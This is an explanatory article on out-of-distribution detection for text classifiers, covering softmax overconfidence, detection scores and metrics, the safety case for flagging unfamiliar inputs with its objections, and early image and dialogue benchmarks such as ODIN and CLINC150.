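# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers: why deployed systems need it and how it differs from image recognition

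## What a text classifier does with text it was not trained for

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, positive and negative reviews, or the departments that could answer a customer's message. Its developers choose the classes and collect examples of each. Once the classifier is in use, people can send it anything, and it will put whatever they send into one of those classes. A detector runs alongside it and picks out the inputs that do not belong, so that the system can decline to answer, ask the user a question or pass the text to a person.

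The term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Research on anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition studies much the same problem, and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, attribute the differences to details of the experiments. They name dialogue systems as the most common application for text. A booking assistant or banking bot supports a limited list of intents (things a user may want done), and researchers call a request that matches none of them out-of-scope.

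### From words to probabilities

Take an invented example, a program that routes support tickets for an online shop to one of three teams: billing, delivery or returns. Its developers start from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. The model turns each ticket into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that stands for the ticket as a whole. In a common design this is the list that the model computes for a special marker at the start of the text. A final layer multiplies the embedding by a separate set of weights for each class and adds up the products, which gives one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

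pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on the labelled tickets, adjusting its weights so that the correct class of each ticket gets a higher probability. Every training ticket belongs to one of the three classes, so fine-tuning does not teach the router to assign low probabilities to a text that belongs to none of them.

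Now a user types "Which vaccinations do I need for Kenya?" Whatever the embedding of this question is, one of the three weighted sums will normally be the largest. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for delivery, 0.5 for returns and 0.2 for billing.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3.0 | 20.09 | 20.09 / 22.96 = 87.5% |
| Returns | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 / 22.96 = 7.2% |
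| Billing | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 / 22.96 = 5.3% |
| Sum | | 22.96 | 100% |

The router sends the question to the delivery team and reports 87.5% confidence. Because the three probabilities must sum to one, the router cannot answer "none of these", and the 87.5% measures only how delivery compares with returns and billing. Subtracting 10 from every logit, which gives −7.0, −9.5 and −9.8, still produces 87.5%. If all the logits were low because the text suits no class, the division would remove that information. The least confident output the router can give is one third for each class, and for a classifier with two classes it is one half for each.

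Such even splits are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. For example, raising the delivery logit from 3.0 to 4.0 increases the confidence from 87.5% to 95.0%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

Developers can add a fourth class for everything else, and some researchers have done so. The router then needs training examples of text that has nothing to do with billing, delivery or returns. Lang and colleagues point out that no collection covers all such text, because language allows endless combinations. A small sample can also bias the detector towards the kinds of outside text it contains.

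A classifier can also be confidently wrong about texts that do belong to one of its classes but cover unfamiliar subject matter. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to separate human-written from machine-generated text. They trained it on nine subject domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this with each of the ten domains held out in turn. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% received a probability of at least 95% for one class or the other, but only 69% of those near-certain predictions were right. Most of the errors were on human-written texts, with 3,019 of the 5,000 (60.4%) classified as machine-generated with near certainty.

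### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data for its task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. A film review is therefore OOD for the ticket router, even if the router's language model processed many film reviews during pretraining. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) explicitly defines ID by the task's dataset and disregards the pretraining data.

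Formally, the training examples are draws from a joint distribution of texts and labels, and an in-distribution input is another draw from it. Nobody can write down the distribution of all support tickets, for example, so researchers use an input's source to decide whether it is in-distribution. They fine-tune a classifier on one dataset, treat that dataset's held-out test examples as in-distribution, and take out-of-distribution examples from another dataset or from classes removed before training. Less often, they have people write inputs that are unsuitable for the classifier.

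Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two kinds of shift from the training data, depending on whether the features that change correlate with the text's label. Semantic shift is a change in content that affects the label, especially when the text belongs to a class absent from training. In their example, a flight-booking bot receives a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of the intents it was trained on, so any intent it picks is wrong.

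Background shift is a change in domain, style or format that leaves the set of labels the same. If a film-review classifier is given book reviews, words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie". Each review still has a correct label, and the classifier may well assign it. Shen and colleagues' experiment with unseen domains, which are also a background shift, shows that classifiers can fail. Real inputs often combine both kinds of shift, and Arora and colleagues classify them by the more prominent one. They exclude inputs meant for an entirely different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for.

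Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the book review. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, want models to generalise to unfamiliar inputs whenever they can, and to detect those that belong to no known class. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, build that preference into their definition of OOD, which mainly covers inputs whose labels are outside the training set. A detector that accepts the book review makes no mistake under this definition, but misses an OOD input under the broader one, which includes background shift. How good a detector looks can therefore depend on which definition a paper uses.

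OOD inputs are also classified by how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble it, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates near-OOD with a classifier for requests to transfer money that receives "What is in my bank accounts?", which belongs to the same domain but a new class. Its far-OOD example is a film-review classifier that receives "Who was the first American in space?"

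The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is a matter of convention. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) treats seven categories of news as in-distribution, and counts both the remaining news categories and Twitter posts on similar topics as near-OOD. Film, hotel and restaurant reviews are far-OOD, and text in languages other than English is classed separately as distinct-OOD. Liu and colleagues count inputs from a different domain as far-OOD, so the Twitter posts would be far-OOD under their rule. A claim that a method handles near-OOD text well therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts were counted as near-OOD.

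### Score, threshold, decision

Detectors differ in what they measure, but most have the same general form. For each input x the detector computes a detection score s(x), a number that is higher for inputs that look in-distribution, and compares it with a threshold λ:

- if s(x) ≥ λ, accept x as ID and use the classifier's answer;
- if s(x) < λ, flag x as OOD.

Some authors, Zhou and colleagues among them, reverse the sign so that a high score means OOD. By convention, the threshold accepts a high fraction of ID data, typically 95%. A developer who has held 1,000 tickets out of training can rank them from highest score to lowest and set λ to the 950th score. This requires no OOD text, which helps because nobody knows in advance what will arrive, but the detector will flag about one legitimate ticket in twenty.

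The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. It is the probability that the classifier gives its top class:

s(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

The classifier has already computed this number, so MSP requires no extra computation. For the vaccination question, the number is 0.875. The router would flag the question with a threshold of 0.90 but forward it to the delivery team with a threshold of 0.80.

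Hendrycks and Gimpel accept that MSP is misleading as a measure of confidence, but argue that it can still be useful for ranking inputs because it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. They trained a small network on six subjects of Reuters news and tested it on stories about two subjects they had left out. The network's average MSP on the unseen subjects was 72%, which looks fairly confident for text that fits none of its classes. Even so, a randomly chosen story from a familiar subject had a higher MSP than one from an unseen subject about 92% of the time. In 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to surpass.

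Ranking texts by maximum softmax probability (MSP) can also fail. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, an MSP threshold of 0.95 would have flagged only 0.6% of the texts from unseen domains. Later detection scores use the logits before normalisation, or the distance between an input's embedding and those of the training examples.

OOD detection differs from calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, and from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers. Selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only some inputs so as to be right more often, depends on misclassification detection. OOD detection is separate from both because a classifier can label an OOD text correctly and still mislabel an in-distribution one. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error, whereas a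 question about vaccinations reaches the wrong inbox without anyone intending it.

### How researchers grade a detector

Ten invented inputs to the ticket router illustrate how the two usual measures work. Five are in-distribution tickets and five are OOD, and the table ranks them by MSP.

| Input | Status | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| You charged my card twice | ID | 0.99 |
| My parcel has not arrived | ID | 0.97 |
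| Is my bank card insured against theft? | OOD | 0.95 |
| How do I send back a jumper? | ID | 0.94 |
| My refund is smaller than what I paid | ID | 0.90 |
| Which vaccinations do I need for Kenya? | OOD | 0.875 |
| Half the order is missing and I want my money back | ID | 0.70 |
| Do you have vacancies in the warehouse? | OOD | 0.65 |
| The film drags in its second half | OOD | 0.55 |
| asdf jkl qwerty | OOD | 0.45 |

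AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. Five ID and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. The bank-card question scores higher than three tickets and the vaccination question scores higher than one, so four pairs are in the wrong order. The other 21 are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 21/25, or 84%.

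AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a working system needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five tickets, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.70, the score of the complaint about the missing half of an order. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the bank-card question and the vaccination question, which are two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

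The same change can affect the two measures very differently. Suppose the complaint about the missing half, which involves both delivery and billing, had scored 0.50 instead of 0.70. The AUROC would fall moderately, from 84% to 76%. The FPR95 would double to 80%, because the threshold would have to drop to 0.50 to keep that ticket, and four of the five OOD inputs would then pass. FPR95 depends heavily on the few hardest ID inputs, while AUROC summarizes the whole ranking. Neither measure reflects how common OOD inputs are in practice, so many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which varies with the proportion of OOD inputs.

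Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, so readers need to check this before comparing results. In FPR95 as defined here, the positive class is ID, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. Arora and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class and report FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat OOD as positive. On the ten inputs above, catching all five OOD texts requires a threshold just over 0.95, which also flags three of the five real tickets. The FAR95 is therefore 60%, while the FPR95 for the same scores was 40%. Setting the FAR95 threshold also requires a sample of the OOD text, which a developer may not have before release.

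The names of the measures do not settle which class is positive either. Liu and colleagues use almost the same name, FAR@95, but treat OOD as the negative class, so their figures are FPR95. The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, because if one swaps the classes and reverses the sign of the scores, every pair keeps its order.

Arora and colleagues report a FAR95 of 76.5% for MSP on a classifier trained on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, with full-length IMDb reviews as the OOD text. A threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the IMDb reviews would also flag about three quarters of the SST-2 excerpts, the text the classifier was built for. This figure cannot be used to work out how many IMDb reviews would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of the excerpts.

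## The case for flagging unfamiliar text, and the views against it

People argue for flagging unfamiliar text because a classifier's mistakes on it can be expensive and easy to miss. The argument has five premises:

1. The text that reaches a deployed classifier changes over time.
2. The classifier's accuracy can fall when the text changes.
3. Its reported confidence need not fall with its accuracy.
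4. Later steps in the system, and the people who use it, act on a confident answer without checking it.
5. A fallback, such as asking the user or passing the text to a person, costs less than an error.

If all five hold, a system that cannot recognise unfamiliar text will make serious mistakes that would have been easy to avoid. This is true even if the classifier handles most unfamiliar text correctly, as long as the remaining errors are serious enough and cannot be identified from its confidence scores.

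### Where the argument comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the best-known form of the argument. It sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, one of which is how systems behave when their inputs change. It notes that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their errors. Systems given inputs that differ from their training data may do badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect. Safety checks that depend on a trained model can fail silently for the same reason.

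Amodei and colleagues describe a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p*. Its developers have many labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. They want the model to perform well on p* as often as possible, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input. The second goal may be achievable even when the first is not, because a model that cannot predict accurately could still estimate that its error rate is high. Training on many different distributions might help with the first goal, but even then, Amodei and colleagues think it is probably still important to predict when an input is too novel for the model to answer well.

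Researchers working on text adopted the argument. Arora and colleagues cite it when they recommend that a system faced with OOD text should abstain, ask for human feedback or gather more information. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* applies it to a document-processing platform, where a detector sends unfamiliar documents to a human expert and the classifier handles the rest. The paper lists changes in user behaviour, law, markets and seasons as reasons documents stop resembling the training data, and warns that overconfident errors can spread down the pipeline. For example, if a new customs rule led to many questions about import duty, the ticket router might send them all to the delivery team, whose software might then open searches for parcels that are not lost.

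The stakes are higher in medicine, law and finance. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list these among the fields that now use large pretrained models, and they count performance under distribution shift as part of a model's reliability. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs each cause of shift with a specific safety problem, so that researchers working on one can use methods developed for the other.

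### What happens to accuracy and confidence

A long record of measurements supports the second premise. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 21 pretrained language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language-understanding tests. They kept GLUE's training data and added 15 test datasets from other sources with the same kinds of label. The models' scores fell by an average of 20.05% on the new datasets. The best model, ELECTRA-large, beat human annotators on the familiar tests (89.18 to 87.10) but did worse than they did on the new ones (74.62 to 80.14). The annotators had seen instructions and a few familiar examples, and Yang and colleagues were still revising the human scores for three of the tasks.

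The results behind the average differ widely between tasks. ELECTRA-large, trained to tell praise from criticism in short excerpts from film reviews, was still right 94.67% of the time on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, compared with 92.36% for people. But when judging whether unfamiliar sentences were grammatical, it scored 37.85 to people's 58.98, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

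Arora and colleagues found a similar spread when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on others. SST-2, IMDb and Yelp contain reviews, while SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. The table shows six of the twelve pairings they tested.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same source | Test data | Accuracy on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
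| SST-2 | 93.8% | Yelp | 94.4% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | IMDb | 92.0% |
| Yelp | 98.2% | SST-2 | 88.9% |
| SNLI | 90.1% | MNLI | 77.9% |
| SNLI | 90.1% | RTE | 67.5% |
| RTE | 75.1% | SNLI | 82.0% |

Accuracy fell in nine of the twelve pairings and rose in three. The rises show that test sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the shift does not account for every point lost on a new source. Still, the drop of 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE is hard to explain by difficulty alone, and a developer could not have predicted from the two sources that this pairing would turn out so much worse than SST-2 to Yelp.

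These figures are for older models, but classifiers in use in 2026 have the same problem. Detectors of AI-written text are a clear example, because their inputs change whenever a company releases a new language model. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector with integrations for Gmail and Substack. They had GPT 5.4, released on March 5, 2026, rewrite abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram classified only 34% of the results as wholly or partly AI-written, although it had been near-perfect on text from older models. Its detection rate rose significantly after an update in May.

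Pangram reported a detection rate of 99.5% for GPT 5.4 at about the same time. Ren and colleagues do not know why the figures differ. They suggest that text length may matter, or that their prompt and abstracts were also unfamiliar to Pangram. If the second explanation is right, the 34% still results from shift, but the shift came from more than the new language model.

Their controlled experiments are easier to interpret. They trained detectors on sentences from one language model and tested them on sentences from another. On output from the model they were trained on, the detectors almost always caught more than 89% of AI-written text. A detector trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text written by gpt-oss-120b. The labels "human" and "AI" stay the same throughout, so this is a background shift by the usual definition. It fits that definition awkwardly, though, because style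 normally counts as background, and here it is what separates the two classes.

Human writing changes as well. To measure the effect, Ren and colleagues trained a detector on human text from 2010 and tested it on abstracts from the following decade, before AI writing was common, so there was no doubt that humans had written them. It recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020, wrongly classifying the rest as AI-written. Retraining on recent text is the obvious remedy, but text written since 2022 may be AI-written, and verified human text is expensive. People also rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, often successfully, but that is an adversarial attack and a separate problem.

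Guardrail models, the classifiers that protect chatbots and AI agents by labelling requests and replies as safe or unsafe, can perform much worse on one kind of text than on another. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested a small open model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on ordinary prompts and on agent traces, which are records of the steps an AI agent took and the tools it used. The model's F1 score was 85.2 on one set of prompts and 9.8 on the agent traces. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. A score of 9.8 means that the model either missed at least nine tenths of the unsafe traces or was wrong in at least nine tenths of its alarms.

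The filter's confidence did not adjust to match. Pham and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. This error rose from 6.1 percentage points on the prompts to 49.2 on the agent traces. Every openly available filter they tested had an error of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. The measure does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, but Pham and colleagues report that on unfamiliar formats a filter is most likely to be wrong when it is most confident. Shen and colleagues' detector of machine-generated text was also overconfident on unseen domains.

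Such filters also illustrate the fourth premise. A deployed filter uses its confidence to decide whether to block a request, let it through or defer it to a reviewer. An unsafe request that the filter confidently labels safe goes through without review. Pham and colleagues therefore want human oversight of their own filter in settings such as healthcare, legal advice and finance.

### When a referral is worth its cost

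Whether a fallback is worth using depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong. A system should refer an input to a person when

P(wrong) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a misrouted ticket costs the online shop 50 euros and a review costs 2 euros. The cut-off is then 2/50, so the router should refer every ticket with more than a 4% chance of error. This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, that the shop has enough reviewers, and that there is time to ask. Amodei and colleagues point out that asking may not be an option in urgent situations.

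The router can estimate P(wrong) as one minus the maximum softmax probability. For "You charged my card twice", with a probability of 0.99, the expected cost of answering is 1% of 50 euros, or 50 cents, so the router should answer. For "Which vaccinations do I need for Kenya?", with a probability of 0.875, the expected cost is 12.5% of 50 euros, or 6.25 euros, so the router should refer it. The rule works in both cases without a separate OOD detector.

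Suppose that 1,000 tickets arrive from a new source and the router assigns 99% confidence to each answer. At that confidence, the expected cost of answering is 50 cents per ticket, so the router answers them all. If only 69% of the answers are right, the share that Shen and colleagues measured for near-certain answers on unseen domains, the chance of error is 31% and the expected cost is 15.50 euros per ticket. The shop loses about 15,500 euros, while reviewing every ticket would have cost 2,000. The rule is sound, but the router supplied it with the wrong probability. A developer can check that probability on held-out tickets from the training source, where the correct answers are known, but tickets from a new source have no known answers to check against.

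An OOD detector could supply the missing information. If q is the probability that an input is OOD, then

P(wrong) = (1 − q) × P(wrong if ID) + q × P(wrong if OOD)

With error rates of 1% on ID text and 31% on OOD text, the chance of error passes the 4% that justifies a review once q, the probability that the text is OOD, exceeds 10%. If the OOD text belongs to a class that the router does not have, every answer is wrong, and a q of just over 3% is enough. If the router does as well on OOD text as on ID text, the chance of error stays at 1% whatever q is, and referring OOD text for review wastes money. In practice a detection score is not a probability, so the developer has to choose a threshold without knowing q.

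The two main objections to flagging concern different terms of this formula. Some researchers argue that developers should make P(wrong if OOD) small, and that pretraining has largely done so already. Others argue that a detector built from a classifier provides little information about q.

### The view that models should handle unfamiliar text

Many researchers expect that a classifier trained on film reviews can also classify book reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2020 that pretrained language models are more robust than earlier models to text that differs from their training data. Arora and colleagues found from accuracy figures that their classifiers generalised well to text from new domains, and suggested that adapting a classifier to these background shifts might be better than detecting them. On this view, flagging a book review creates needless work, because the classifier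 would have labelled it correctly.

Developers can widen what a classifier handles in several ways. *CREST* (2025), for example, describes a safety filter intended to cover 100 languages. Its developers group the languages into clusters, choose one or two well-resourced languages from each, and translate the training data into those 13 languages. They rely on similarities between languages for the filter to work on the other 87.

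Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard, the filter that had done badly on agent traces, on 1,000 safety cases, each of which could appear as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, or the trace of one or several agents. The training pulls together the embeddings of different versions of the same case. It also penalises confidence on one version that exceeds the probability the model gives the correct label on the others. The F1 score on the agent-trace test rose from 9.8 to 66.4, and the calibration error fell from 49.2 to 7.9 points. Performance on ordinary prompts barely changed. But the developers had to know in advance that the filter would face agent traces, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that it will work on entirely new subject areas, tools or policies.

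Ren and colleagues adapt the detector after new text arrives, so they don't need to know in advance what that text will be like. They start with text known to be human and a pool of unlabelled text from current use. They train the detector to classify all the known text as human, but as little of the pool as possible. Human texts in the pool resemble the known ones, so the detector still classifies them as human. It rejects text from a new language model, provided that the text differs from human writing. To deal with changes in human writing, they reverse the roles and start with known AI text. This detector recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020, while the ordinary detector's rate fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. However, the adapted detector was worse at catching AI text, and the method needs a pool that already contains enough of the new kind of writing.

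An older method gives more weight to training examples that are typical of the new source. It assumes that the correct label for a given text is the same under the training distribution p₀ and the new distribution p*, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). A developer can then multiply the weight of each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Amodei and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes extremely unstable unless the two distributions are close, and that nobody can test the assumption about labels without labelled examples from the new source. If the assumption is false, the method can fail without anyone noticing.

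None of these methods can produce a correct answer when the right class does not exist. None of the three teams handles vaccinations, so the router cannot send a vaccination query to the right one, however well it generalises. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, so they disagree with the safety argument mainly about background shift.

### The view that detectors answer the wrong question

The second objection is that a classifier trained only on ID classes is ill-suited to detecting distribution shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument while accepting that shifts occur and matter. Detectors that use the classifier's probabilities measure whether it is unsure which label to assign, while those that use its embeddings measure whether an input looks unusual given the features it has learned. Neither method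 directly tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles, so if a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence. The ticket router's training likewise didn't require it to learn what separates tickets from travel questions. The router also has low confidence on some ordinary tickets, such as the complaint about a half-delivered order that also asks for a refund, because two teams could handle it.

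On this view, better scores and larger models may improve results on particular tests without removing the mismatch. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to generalise to shifted inputs or to detect them, because the two goals can conflict. For instance, training a classifier to be unsure about outside examples can make it worse at classifying inputs it should handle.

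Defenders of detection can reply that a score may be useful without directly measuring whether an input is unfamiliar, just as a smoke alarm is useful without directly measuring fire. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed no more than that for maximum softmax probability. How much the mismatch matters depends on how often dogs look like trucks to a classifier, or travel questions look like delivery tickets, and we can't determine that by arguing about what classifiers learn.

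### Five questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address.

1. Do methods designed for images work on text? Many detection scores come from image recognition, as does most of Li and colleagues' evidence against them. A failure on photographs need not recur on text, and neither need a success.

2. Which kinds of shift do detectors catch? Someone who wants classifiers to generalise would be content with a detector that catches new classes and ignores new styles. That detector would have been no help with the agent traces, where a change of format was enough to defeat the filter.

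3. What does scale change? In GLUE-X, the largest T5 model had about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, but its loss on unfamiliar text was only slightly smaller, at 16.98% against 18.57%. A version of Qwen3Guard more than six times as large did no better on agent traces, with an F1 of 8.3. GPT-5.2, a far larger general-purpose model, reached 66.5 on the same traces. If the largest models make few errors on unfamiliar text, the safety argument loses much of its force for anyone who can afford to run them.

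4. Are the flagged texts the ones the classifier gets wrong? The cost rule depends on errors, and a text's origin matters only so far as it predicts them. A detector could separate two sources perfectly and still send reviewers nothing but texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

5. What does flagging cost? With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID text, a shop that receives 10,000 ordinary tickets a day would send 500 of them to reviewers unnecessarily. At 2 euros each that is 1,000 euros, so the detector would have to prevent 20 misroutings a day, at 50 euros each, to pay for its false alarms alone.

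## How text differs from images, and why research on text came later

Early research on out-of-distribution detection covered both images and text. When Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detection score in 2016, they tested it on images, text and speech. Over the next few years, computer vision researchers developed many methods and shared benchmarks, while researchers did less work on text and concentrated on dialogue systems. Some techniques that work on images also have no direct equivalent for text.

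### The first experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews on IMDb, then tested it on product reviews and snippets by professional film critics as OOD text. Other classifiers sorted newsgroup posts or Reuters stories by subject, with some subjects left out of training to serve as OOD text. Another model labelled each word in Wall Street Journal articles as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and its OOD text came from tweets and blogs. The table compares these results with those from three of their image tests.

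| Training data | OOD data | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| IMDb film reviews | Critics' snippets | 94% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 80% |
| Wall Street Journal | Blogs | 61% |
| Photos of 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Photos of scenes | 95% |
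| Photos of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | Photos of scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% |

Out-of-distribution detection was not clearly harder for text than for images. The worst result came from the blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are. The model gave its top label an average probability of 93% on words from blogs, so its confidence was little help in detecting them.

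These text classifiers were very simple by later standards. The one for film reviews averaged the vectors of all the words in a review. Those vectors started from random values, so the classifier had none of the knowledge that a pretrained language model brings.

### Methods and benchmarks for images

The next advance was for images only. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which makes two changes to MSP without retraining the classifier. The first divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

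pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Liang and colleagues often set T to 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. The tiny differences that remain can still change how inputs rank. The table shows this for two invented messages to the ticket router.

| Message | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vaccinations do I need for Kenya? | 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 87.5% | 33.392% |
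| Where is the refund for the jumper I sent back? | 6.0, 4.2, −3.0 | 85.8% | 33.453% |

At the usual temperature of 1, MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top class and the runner-up. The refund question suits both the returns team and the billing team, so it scores below the vaccination question. At a high temperature, MSP depends on the average gap between the top class and all the others. The refund question then scores above the vaccination question, because it clearly has nothing to do with delivery.

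ODIN's second change alters the image itself before the classifier scores it:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log p_top(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each colour value in the image to raise the probability of the top class. ODIN moves each value a small distance ε in that direction and computes the score on the altered image. This tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two.

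ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped photos from another collection as OOD inputs. The relative reduction was smaller in harder tests. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with resized photos from the same outside collection, the FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images, which a developer would not normally have. They report that the choice of tuning images makes little difference, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the procedure so that choosing ε needs no OOD data.

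Many more methods followed, and their results were hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that some papers gave results only for datasets where their method did well, and that even papers using the same benchmark prepared the images differently. Scores on some benchmarks had already passed 99%, which left no room for meaningful improvement. OpenOOD put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection. It separates near-OOD from far-OOD datasets, and its developers removed OOD images that showed an ID class. For CIFAR-10, they deleted 1,207 images from one outside collection and 1,305 from another.

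*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) raised the number of methods to 40. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still used OpenOOD's pairings to explain how researchers test detectors on images.

### Text research gathers around dialogue

Testing out-of-distribution detection requires inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and few text datasets had any. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, compared seven earlier collections of short queries and found that none offered a feasible way to test out-of-scope detection. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that are out of scope. The intents fall into ten domains, such as banking, travel and kitchen, with 15 in each.

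Larson and colleagues first asked crowd workers what they would say to an artificial assistant about each domain, and sorted the answers into intents by hand. Other workers then rephrased queries or wrote new ones for a described situation. Each intent ended up with 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The training set was about the size a team with a small budget could collect. The researchers put all of a worker's in-scope queries in the same split, so that a classifier could not score better by recognising that worker's habits.

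Some of the out-of-scope queries were workers' failed attempts to write a query for one of the intents. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were out-of-scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

The resulting near-OOD text resembles supported requests. "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, while "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to a supported intent.

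Larson and colleagues tested several classifiers, including BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the dataset. They tried three ways to detect out-of-scope queries: adding a 151st class for them, setting a threshold on the classifier's probability, and training a separate classifier to filter queries first. The table gives BERT's results.

| Approach | Accuracy on the 150 intents | Out-of-scope queries caught |
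|---|---|---|
| 151st class, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on the probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate filter, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate filter, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added | 96.0% | 40.4% |

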